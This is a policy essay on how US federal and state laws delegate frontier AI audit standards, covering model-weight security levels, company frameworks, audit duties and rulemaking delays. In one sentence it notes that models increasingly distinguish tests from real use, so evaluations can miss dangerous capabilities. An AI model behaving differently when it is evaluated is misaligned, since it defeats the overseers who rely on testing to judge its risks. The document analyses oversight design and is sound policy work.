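# Delegating frontier AI safety and security standards to agencies and private standards bodies through legislation

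## Why frontier AI audits need standards, and the kinds of standard involved

A frontier AI audit is an outside examination of a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The auditor reads internal documents, interviews staff, tests models and systems the public never sees, and reports on how well the company controls the dangers they pose. Illinois has passed a law requiring such audits, and a bill before the US Congress would require them nationwide. To reach a verdict, an auditor needs a standard, which is a written statement of what the company must do or achieve. Few standards exist for frontier AI, so a legislature that orders audits has to write them itself or delegate the work to a government agency or a private body.

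Suppose the law requires an auditor to determine whether a company's model weights are adequately protected. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Even a competent security expert could not settle the question by inspection alone, because "adequately" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which thieves the company must be able to stop.

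RAND's 2024 study of how to secure model weights shows why an audit's result depends on which attackers a company is required to withstand. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and defined five security levels by the attackers each would probably defeat. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 2 most opportunistic professionals, and level 3 criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 stops most standard operations by leading state hackers, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A company that keeps its weights only on guarded servers, encrypts them, gives staff hardware security keys and pays outsiders to review its defences is using level 2 measures. An auditor can pass the company if it only has to withstand opportunists. The same measures are inadequate if it must also withstand a disgruntled engineer, because RAND's level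 2 does not cover insiders.

An auditor needs to know what evidence is enough, as well as which attacker the company should be able to stop. One auditor might read the security policy, another might inspect how the servers are set up, and a third might hire a team to try to steal the weights. RAND's benchmark for level 3 includes such an attempt, by an elite external team with access to the company's designs and code. The three auditors could easily reach different verdicts on the same company without any of them making a mistake.

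### Three kinds of standard

Frontier AI laws usually identify the companies they cover by the computing power used in training, and some also test for company size. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, these thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. The Act is still a bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction and referral to two committees on 23 July 2026, and no later action.

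*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both activities depend on deep access to non-public information. The standards come in three kinds.

A safety standard sets a level or method for assessing and reducing the harm a model could cause. The developer Anthropic had one in the earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined levels of model capability and the measures that would keep risk acceptable at each. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the measures in place in time.

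A security standard does the same for protecting models, above all their weights, from theft and tampering. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for RAND's top security level. One provision requires data passing between a developer's secure sites to go through two encryption devices from different suppliers, each validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. An auditor can check this by inspecting the devices and their certificates.

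An audit-process standard governs the auditor's independence, competence, access, evidence and reporting. For example, the FRONTIER Act includes a rule that neither the developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

The three kinds of standard are not equally hard to write. A security standard can draw on decades of government practice, as Thiergart and colleagues did when they based their draft on NIST SP 800-53, the US catalogue of security controls, and on the construction rules for intelligence facilities. An audit-process standard can draw on financial auditing. A safety standard has much less to draw on. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend are notoriously difficult to construct, and finds little agreement on which risks matter most.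 The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing can miss a dangerous capability. Drafters who set a single deadline for all three will probably allow too much time for one and too little for another.

### The company's own framework or an outside standard

An auditor can check whether a company keeps its own promises or whether it meets a standard that someone else wrote. The FRONTIER Act provides for both. Each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document saying how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must hire a third party every year to audit whether it complies. The framework has to cover "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights", but the bill doesn't specify how strong that security must be. Unless a regulator does, a company that promises modest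 security and delivers it passes the audit. For very large developers, a licensed private body, called an independent verification organization (IVO), also judges whether their framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", regardless of what the company promised.

A company can also change its promises. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy's change log that on 14 May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, which applies to its more dangerous models, to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. If an auditor had found that such an insider could steal the model weights, the finding would have been a failure to comply before that date but outside the audit afterwards, even with no change to the servers or staff.

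Audits against a company's own framework are still useful because they catch false claims, which outsiders currently have few ways to detect. But they also encourage companies to promise less, since each additional commitment is one more that an auditor could find they had broken. Competition also discourages commitments. According to GovAI, Anthropic now argues that some of its former commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a developer that holds back alone may fall behind. Whether or not this excuses the change, it is an argument for a common outside standard.

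### Five jobs for the law to assign

If a legislature wants to require secure model weights and penalize violations, someone must state the goal, write the standard, approve it, check compliance and enforce the result. The FRONTIER Act and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bill, show one way to divide these five jobs.

| Job | For model weights, this means deciding | Who does it under the FRONTIER Act |
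|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal | that nobody may take or alter the weights without authority | Congress |
| Writing the standard | which attackers to stop, by what measures, on what evidence | the developer, subject to minimum requirements from an Under Secretary of Commerce; IVOs propose their own methods |
| Approving it | that the text is good enough to use | the Under Secretary, for the minimum requirements and the IVOs' methods |
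| Checking compliance | whether this company meets it | a third-party auditor, and an IVO for very large developers |
| Enforcing | what happens if it does not | the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day |

The summary lists no step at which an official approves a company's framework before it takes effect. The minimum requirements have to take the place of that approval, and the Under Secretary decides how strict they are.

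The bill defines acceptable mitigation as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This makes sense as a goal, but it is not yet a standard, because it gives auditors no method for comparing the two. An auditor who applied it directly would have to weigh the value of, say, faster drug research against a small chance of a cyberattack that kills more than 50 people. Under the bill, applicants for IVO licences propose the benchmarks and metrics, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate, so much of the standard-writing would take place in licence applications.

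### Statute, regulation and voluntary standard

A standard can have three legal forms, and the form determines who can change it. A statute binds everyone it covers, and only the legislature can amend it, which in the United States normally takes a vote of both chambers and the signature of the president or governor. A regulation is also binding, within the authority a statute gives an agency. A US federal agency usually changes a regulation through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which it publishes a proposal, takes comments, answers them and issues a final rule. The FRONTIER Act would use this procedure, with the first rules due 180 days after enactment and a review of the framework requirements at least once a year.

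A voluntary standard is a technical document that committees at a standards body, usually a private organisation, agree on under a set procedure. It has no legal force of its own, so it binds a company only through a contract or when a statute or regulation makes it compulsory. The standards body can revise it without going to the legislature, but committees that work by consensus often take years.

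Company frameworks are quicker to change than any of these. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Easy revision keeps a framework up to date with the technology, but it also lets the company relax a requirement that has become inconvenient, as the insider example suggests. A drafter should therefore ask who controls revisions as well as how long they take.

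### What exists at the end of 2026

Company frameworks are the most common documents in the field. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and describe most risk management as still voluntary. Anthropic (2026) called its policy a voluntary framework when announcing version 3.0. Some frameworks are detailed, but each company chooses its own thresholds, so passing an audit under one framework is little evidence of how the company would fare under a competitor's.

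In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, which gives organisations guidance on how to govern, map, measure and manage risk but lets them decide how much risk to tolerate. *NIST SP 800-218A*, a supplement to NIST's guidance on secure software, adds protecting model weights as a high-priority task. Neither document sets a threshold at which a frontier model becomes too dangerous to release.

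Companies can be audited against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, and receive a certificate if they pass. The certificate covers the company's management system, including whether it has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews the results. A developer could meet all of these requirements and still build a model that gives real help to someone making a biological weapon.

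Standards for securing model weights are more developed. RAND's security levels list concrete measures, though its researchers call them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and warn that judging which real systems conform is difficult and even controversial. Their experts agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers can do but much less about the strongest, so the benchmarks have the weakest support at levels 4 and 5, where the stakes are highest. Thiergart and colleagues have come closest to a usable text, but it is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, and covers only measures that a developer must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware. They list as open questions whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a hostile state.

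There are respectable accounts of what it takes to stop each class of thief, but there is no agreed rule that a model of a certain danger must have a certain level of protection, and more drafting by security engineers will not fill that gap. In the SL5 draft, the developer designates which models need the protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes parallel levels for a developer's research know-how and calls its scheme "conditional rather than prescriptive". It describes what would protect a given secret from a given attacker, and organisations decide which secrets to protect. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found the same lack across the field. They found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria for auditing frontier AI, and existing regulation generally required companies to have policies but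 specified little about what those policies must achieve.

### The case for delegation, and the case against

The case for delegation is that legislators lack the knowledge to write frontier AI safety and security standards and the time to keep rewriting them. Few could say whether Level 3 validation of an encryption device is enough, and the right answer may change within a legislative session. Brundage and colleagues observe that traditional standards take years to update while AI capabilities change within months, and that most governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts. A supporter of the FRONTIER Act writing in Policy Gradients praises it for drawing on industry specialists' expertise and capacity while the Department of Commerce sets the licensing criteria. California has gone further in its frontier AI law, SB 53, under which developers design their own risk practices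 and government bodies verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains this approach on the grounds that rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Delegation lets a legislature impose the duty now and leave others to supply and revise the details.

The first objection to delegation is that much of this detail is not technical. Requiring a company to stop criminals but not foreign intelligence services determines how much risk the public bears and how much developers spend, and voters cannot remove a standards committee that gets it wrong. The second objection is delay. If the standards come late, the audit duty may already be in force, and auditors will have little to use except the companies' own frameworks. The third is capture, where the industry controls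 the standard-setter meant to check it. The people who know most about protecting weights tend to work for the companies that hold them, and Thiergart and colleagues thank serving security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI for contributions to their draft. That is not evidence of bad faith, and the draft would probably be worse without such people, but it shows how few experts are available. Private work is also not necessarily faster. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewers of a developer's policy blueprint point out that with roughly five frontier laboratories to examine, government assessment could be both quicker and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from nothing.

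## Deciding what the statute itself should say

A legislature that delegates standards must first decide which questions to answer in the statute itself. Its choices about which companies to cover, what harm to prevent, whether to require audits and how to penalize violations determine who carries a burden and how heavy it is. Legislators can reasonably settle those matters in the statute and leave the testing methods open. The level of safety to require is harder to settle, because it is a political choice that nobody yet knows how to express as a test.

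### Scope, harm, duty and penalties

A company has to know whether a law covers it before it can comply, so the statute should define its own scope. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, sets a training threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, the same as the FRONTIER Act's, and counts fine-tuning as well as the original training run toward it. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

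Numerical thresholds in a statute go out of date. In the findings of SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, the legislature accepts that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that it may then need to legislate again (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law also requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of the models and developers covered, but the legislature makes the decision (Goodwin, 2025). An August 2025 draft gave the Attorney General authority to make regulatory updates (analysed in Stanford Law School, 2025). An official can act faster than a legislature, but moving a threshold changes which companies face penalties, which is a good reason to leave the final decision to elected legislators.

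The statute's choice of what to measure matters as well as the number it sets. California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, was introduced on 7 December 2026 to strengthen SB 53. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary by the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, defines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. A spending test would cover a company that trains powerful models before it has customers, which a revenue test would miss.

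Deciding which harm to prevent is even more clearly a job for legislators. Illinois defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Sixty separate murders committed with a model's help would fall outside the definition because they are not a single incident. That limit may be right for a law about catastrophes, but technical committees have no special authority to set it.

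Defining a term in the statute helps only if people can apply the definition. Under the text that the Illinois Senate passed, a developer must report the theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied the weights and did nothing with them for a year, the developer would not have to report the theft under that heading. Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including an attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, met the reporting threshold in California's SB 53. Reviewers at the Institute for Security and Technology point to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the definition of an incident that companies must report was still not settled.

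The statute should also require audits, because an agency that is merely permitted to require them may never do so. Even legislatures have struggled to keep audit requirements in their bills. The August 2025 draft of SB 53 had a section on independent audits, but the enacted law requires none. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York passed an audit requirement in its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, then removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

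The statute should set penalties along with the duty, since they determine whether a company has reason to take the duty seriously. According to Latham & Watkins, the Illinois maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state Attorney General can sue. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of that revenue. That is a weak deterrent on its own, although a public finding that a company broke its safety promises could cost it more in lost customers.

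### Rules and principles

Once the goal and the duty are in the text, the drafter has to decide how much detail to add. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a choice between rules and principles. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. Drivers know in advance whether they are obeying a speed limit, and the police can check it with a camera. But a rule can be wrong for the conditions, it needs updating when conditions change, and people can comply with its wording while defeating its purpose. The paper cites Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as an example. A principle lasts longer and leaves companies free to find better methods, but it provides less certainty about what is legal and makes more work for whoever enforces it.

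Few laws consist purely of broad principles or purely of detailed rules, so Schuett and colleagues recommend choosing separately for each requirement. The first step is to set the maximum level of detail. A detailed rule makes sense if people understand the risk well and know what conduct would reduce it. The case for one is also stronger when companies need legal certainty, or when their interests conflict with the public's. The second step is to decide who should write the detail. That depends on who has the knowledge, who can revise the text quickly enough, whose interests fit the law's purpose, and whether the delegating body can supervise its delegate or take the job back.

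They applied these questions to nine safety practices and got different answers for different ones:

- Requirements to report information to government can already be quite specific, because it is relatively clear what officials should ask for.
- Security controls fall in the middle. National security experts know a great deal about sophisticated thieves, but attacks specific to AI are less well understood.
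- Requirements for testing models should stay abstract for now. Drawing out a model's full abilities takes skill and inside knowledge, and the best technique can differ from one model to the next.
- The same goes for policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities, since experts disagree widely about which safeguards are adequate for which dangers.

This supports treating safety and security standards separately, but Schuett and colleagues also warn against too much detail in voluntary standards as well as in statutes. In 2024 they doubted that either regulators or standards bodies could specify good testing methods, because most of the expertise was inside the companies. A legislature cannot solve that problem by naming a standards body and setting a deadline.

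American nuclear regulation shows that detailed rules can fail even when the regulator is well informed. Regulators first set specific requirements for power plants, meant to keep the risk of a meltdown acceptable. These were burdensome and did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. From the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards principles. Schuett and colleagues note that, unlike in AI, regulators initially knew more than the industry because nuclear technology began in the military. AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry, which makes early detailed rules even riskier.

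Schuett and colleagues propose starting with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and making the regime more specific as good practice emerges. They think this should be done only if regulators and third parties closely oversee companies, with the power to see relevant information and correct bad practice, and if governments urgently build the expertise to do this. They suggest it may make sense to station some regulators in developers' offices. Without such oversight, a company decides for itself what "acceptable" means, and Schuett and colleagues expect market pressure to push developers to invest too little in safety.

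The conditions matter a great deal for an audit law, because an auditor has less power than a regulator. A regulator with enough discretion can decide that a company's safeguards are inadequate and order it to improve them, while an auditor hired by the company compares what it finds with a text and writes a report. A law that relies on auditors therefore needs a more specific text than one that relies on a strong regulator, even if the details are in a regulation or standard instead of the statute.

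A statute can often require a step without specifying the method. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a possible rule requiring developers to evaluate a frontier system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. An auditor can easily check whether and when a company did this, and the statute need not list the tests, which would soon be out of date. But a company could satisfy the rule with a very poor evaluation, so someone still has to define what counts as an adequate one.

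### Three state texts compared

California's SB 53 relies most heavily on disclosure. Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to a list of topics, the first of which is incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". But a company can describe its approach to standards without adopting any. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that the law does not specify the standards. The company chooses them, and no outsider has to check the result.

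Illinois adopted much of this text and added a yearly audit. The version the Senate passed lists ten topics for the framework, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and risks from models the company uses only internally. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job. Its work must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports the same requirement in the enacted law.

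The wording resembles the language of financial auditing, where professional bodies wrote the standards long ago. Nobody has written such standards for frontier AI. Under the Senate's text, the duties of the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security include running a channel for incident reports, registering developers and collecting their fees. From January 2029 the agency must also report each year on AI safety and recommend any changes to the law. But none of the Act's operative sections directs the agency, the Attorney General or any private body to write or approve auditing standards.

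Lawyers and researchers already describe the audit in different ways. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* refers to audits "examining model risks and mitigations". Cooley, another law firm, describes an audit of compliance with the Act but tells clients that AI audits involve verifying that safeguards work. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reads the duty more narrowly, as a check that a developer follows its own framework. The Act's text is closest to the narrow reading, because it calls for an audit of compliance with the section that contains the framework and reporting duties. But it also requires a "detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls, which an ambitious auditor could use to justify a much broader audit.

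AB 1 would put more of the substance in the statute. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and again before release, even if their own frameworks did not require it. The state would embed evaluators in large developers, and the California Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, for instance to contain an incident. In the summary, Bauer-Kahan does not say who would decide what counts as an adequate assessment. If the final text does not assign that decision to anyone, the evaluators will have to make it themselves, and two of them could apply different standards to competing companies.

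| | SB 53 (California, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | AB 1 (California, introduced December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety duty | publish a framework and follow it | publish a framework and follow it | also assess risk before internal use and release |
| Required outside check | none | yearly audit | embedded evaluators |
| Who chooses the checker | nobody | the developer | the state |
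| Who writes the safety detail | the developer | the developer | not stated in the author's summary |
| Who writes the standards for the check | not applicable | nobody named | not stated in the author's summary |

### A vague framework, followed to the letter

Suppose a large developer publishes a framework with a sentence or two on each required topic. It promises to review catastrophic risks before each release, apply the safeguards it considers appropriate, protect its model weights in line with industry practice, and consult outside experts where it sees fit. The company can keep all of these promises even if each review is a one-hour meeting in which a manager decides that the existing safeguards are appropriate, consults nobody, and files a note.

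SB 53 does not require an audit. If the company hired an auditor voluntarily, the auditor could truthfully report that the company had followed its framework. The state could argue that a sentence or two does not really describe how the company sets its thresholds, but the law sets no minimum level of detail for that description.

In Illinois, an auditor would review the company's files every year. The auditor would have to say whether the company had substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the internal controls, and explain its own methods and what it reviewed. It could also report if the framework left out one of the ten topics, the manager had skipped a meeting, or nobody senior was responsible for carrying out the framework.

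The auditor would have no clear basis for reporting that a one-hour review was too short or that a criminal gang could steal the weights. Even the promise to consult experts where the company sees fit arguably meets the statute's requirement, which is only to describe how the company approaches using third parties. A strict auditor might treat the lack of any defined threshold as a material deviation, while a lenient one might accept the manager's judgement as the company's approach, and without written standards neither would clearly be wrong. The developer may not make payment depend on the result, but it chooses its auditor every year and can avoid the strict one. An auditor could add that the safeguards look inadequate, but the statute does not require this, and the public would probably read "substantially complied" as good news.

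Illinois can fine large developers that don't comply with their own frameworks, which gives them more reason to promise little. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights finds that several developers already publish statements such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor can meaningfully check.

Under AB 1, the evaluators could ask whether the one-hour meeting counted as an assessment of catastrophic risk. They could also ask whether the company had assessed the model before its own staff began to use it, a step its framework never promised. If it had not, keeping its promises would be no defence. The bill would impose a minimum duty to assess, but its author has yet to identify the standard an assessment must meet, so it is unclear whether the evaluators could report that one took place but was too weak.

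### Ordering audits before standards exist

The technology industry's main objection to the Illinois law was that it required audits too early. The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress said there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or authoritative safety standards. But the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill.

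The news group CNHI reports that John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, told a committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Amendments then added detail on who could do the work, and the text the Senate passed requires demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. That largely addresses Curran's objection, but not that of Ninia Linero of the trade group TechNet, who complained after the amendments that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

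Supporters reply that requiring audits will produce the standards, and that few people will have a reason to finish them if legislators wait for finished standards first. Companies that must buy an audit create a market, firms enter it and develop methods, and the better methods spread. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights makes this market argument and adds that the first audits are not due until 2028, which leaves time to prepare. It also points out that checking whether a company keeps its own promises is a modest task that doesn't require agreement on how safe a model should be. Brundage and colleagues similarly expect auditing to help update standards in light of real outcomes.

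Parts of the Illinois law should help with this. Each audit report must explain its method, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Unless redactions hide the useful parts, auditors can see how their competitors work, and critics can complain when an auditor checks very little. Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, says in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* that developers might use the big four accounting firms or smaller research organisations such as METR and Transluce. A good audit probably needs both the accountants' experience in testing whether a company's controls operate as described and METR's experience in testing what models can do. Early audits may show how to combine them.

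The reply is convincing for standards on how to conduct an audit, but much less so for standards on how safe a model or how secure its weights must be. The Illinois law creates demand for auditors who can check whether a company followed its framework. They will get better at sampling records, interviewing staff and testing controls. The law does not require them to judge whether the framework is good enough, so they have little reason to develop a way of doing so. Developers also pay for the audits and have no obvious interest in a more demanding test. After several years, Illinois could have competent auditors but still know no more about what level of safety to require.

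According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), drafters of many US bills on private verification acknowledge the lack of standards and rely instead on existing guidance from federal, state, international and academic sources. This guidance gives auditors a starting point, but relying on it won't give a statute a risk threshold if the guidance doesn't set one.

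Illinois has two ways to improve matters without a new statute. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the state's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. The agency could do this quickly, and careful auditors could cite the guidance when a client objects, but other auditors could ignore it without breaking any rule. The second way depends on federal action. Under the Senate's text, the agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance whose incident-reporting and audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and developers can then comply with those instead. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, its requirements might qualify. The clause doesn't cover private bodies' standards unless a federal law, regulation or guidance document adopts them first.

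A legislature still drafting its bill can fix this more easily. It can keep the audit duty and name the body that must write the auditing standards. It can also separately assign someone to decide what an adequate framework contains, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights urges other states to do. An auditor who found the one-hour review would then have criteria to judge it against.

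## Directing a government agency to write the standards

Illinois required audits without naming anyone to write the standards for them. A legislature can avoid this gap by directing a government agency to write the standards, as the FRONTIER Act would do at the federal level. The agency's standards would bind every covered company, and officials who answer to elected politicians would be responsible for them. The quality of the standards would depend on how clearly the statute describes the job and on whether the agency has the people, money and time to do it.

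### What the FRONTIER Act would delegate

Section 3(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would require a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, review them at least once a year and update them where necessary. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary. The regulations must address everything that section 4(a) requires a framework to cover. That includes how a developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests its models against them, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. It also includes outside assessment, the security of model weights, incident response, internal governance, updates to the framework, and the use of widely accepted practices.

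The phrase "minimum requirements" leaves open how much the Under Secretary could demand. A modest regulation would require companies to describe their weight security in more detail, while a stronger one would specify which attackers they have to stop. The bill's wording can support the stronger version, but section 4(a) requires only "information relating to how" a developer does each thing, and the Office of Rep. Trahan calls the rulemaking power "narrow" in its summary. A company challenging a demanding security rule in court would quote both. If Congress wants the Under Secretary to set actual levels of protection, it should say so in section 3(b).

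According to the summary of the FRONTIER Act, a company's framework must conform to the minimum requirements. But section 4(a) of the bill lists the conditions a framework must satisfy without mentioning the regulations. The penalty clause covers violations of section 4, so it may not reach a company whose framework falls short of the regulations. A court might well infer the missing duty, since the regulations would otherwise have little purpose, but one more sentence in section 4(a) would settle the question. The yearly audit does not solve the problem, because it tests whether a company follows its own framework, not whether that framework meets the regulations.

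Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill. BillTrack50 lists five cosponsors: Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and Democrats Lori Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. Obernolte and Trahan had circulated a draft in June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill is narrower. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. The July bill's sponsors present it as a way to control the largest developers without burdening the rest. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says it would give developers "clear rules of the road", and Franklin stresses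 that it covers only a handful of companies.

LegiScan still lists the bill as pending in committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of that summer's AI bills had reached the House floor. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### One security standard, from draft to court

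The FRONTIER Act requires notice-and-comment rulemaking under section 553 of title 5 of the US Code. Under this process, the Under Secretary might, for example, want a rule requiring large developers to be able to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees from stealing model weights, which is roughly RAND's level 3. Each developer would have to prove that it can do this every year by hiring an outside team to attempt the theft.

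The durations below are estimates for a rule that companies contest but do not fight at every step.

| Stage | What happens to the security rule | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | officials choose the attackers, write the test and estimate its costs | 6 to 9 months |
| First White House review | other departments comment on the draft | 2 to 3 months |
| Public comment | the agency publishes the proposal and anyone may respond | 2 months |
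| Revision | officials answer the main objections and change the text | 6 to 9 months |
| Second White House review | other departments comment on the final version | 2 to 3 months |
| Waiting period | companies prepare before the rule takes effect | 1 to 2 months |
| Court challenge | a company or trade group asks a judge to strike the rule down | 1 to 3 years, usually with the rule in force |

Without the court case, this adds up to between 19 and 28 months. The bill allows 180 days.

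Drafting the standards would be difficult because the best evidence is secret. Intelligence agencies may know how foreign spies and criminals have tried to steal model weights, but the Under Secretary could not publish most of that information. Commenters would have to discuss the threat without seeing the intelligence, and a judge would see a public record with less evidence than the officials had.

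The comments would conflict. A developer might object that giving an outside team access to its designs creates a security risk. A smaller company might say that vetting every engineer would cost too much, while security researchers might call the rule too weak for a model that a foreign government badly wants. The agency has to respond to the significant points and explain its choices, but it does not have to satisfy every commenter. If it added leading state hackers to the list of attackers, the final rule could differ so much from the proposal that the agency would have to publish it for another round of comments.

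Real rules have often taken longer than this one. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the 16 regulations it reviewed had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The unsettled definition in the 2022 cyber incident law is a closer comparison, because that law also required an agency to define technical duties for private companies.

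An agency can work faster if it already has experienced staff and authority over an industry. New York's Department of Financial Services proposed a cybersecurity regulation for banks and insurers in September 2016, revised it after comments, and put it into effect on 1 March 2017. A major amendment took longer, from a first public draft in July 2022 to adoption in November 2023. Even that was faster than the estimate for the hypothetical rule. A new federal office would have to hire staff before it could start drafting.

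The annual review in section 3(b) is therefore less useful than it looks. If changing a rule takes two years, the agency will still be working on the first revision when the next two reviews fall due. It would be better to put the lasting parts in the regulation and the parts likely to change in guidance. The regulation could name the attackers and require an outside team to attempt a theft. Guidance could list the techniques the team should try, and officials could update that list in weeks. The guidance would not legally bind companies, but a company that ignored it would need to give its auditor a good explanation.

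### Which agency should do it

An agency that writes frontier AI standards needs the legal power to bind companies, staff who understand the models, and enough money to sustain both. No existing American body has all three.

| Body | Power to make binding rules | Money | Useful experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security (proposed) | yes, within the limits of the FRONTIER Act | fees for the developer register only | none yet |
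| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | no | up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | testing models, technical guidance |
| New York's office under the RAISE Act | yes, under that Act | charges on large developers | its parent department regulates banks' cybersecurity |
| State emergency agencies in Illinois and California | narrow, mainly recognising equivalent federal rules | registration fees in Illinois | incident response |

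The proposed Under Secretary would have the clearest legal authority but would start with no staff. The FRONTIER Act lets the office charge developers fees to cover the cost of running a register of large companies, but not the cost of writing standards, and the sponsors' summary lists no section that provides other funding. The bill provides for expert panels, but only to advise on licences for private verifiers. Section 3(b) requires the Under Secretary to take public comments on the minimum requirements, but not to consult anyone with technical knowledge before drafting them.

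The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, which writes voluntary guidance and has no tradition of regulating companies. One advantage is that developers may share information more freely with scientists who cannot fine them. But CAISI is small. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a bill to give the center a permanent legal basis would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed removing a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire, but withdrew that proposal too.

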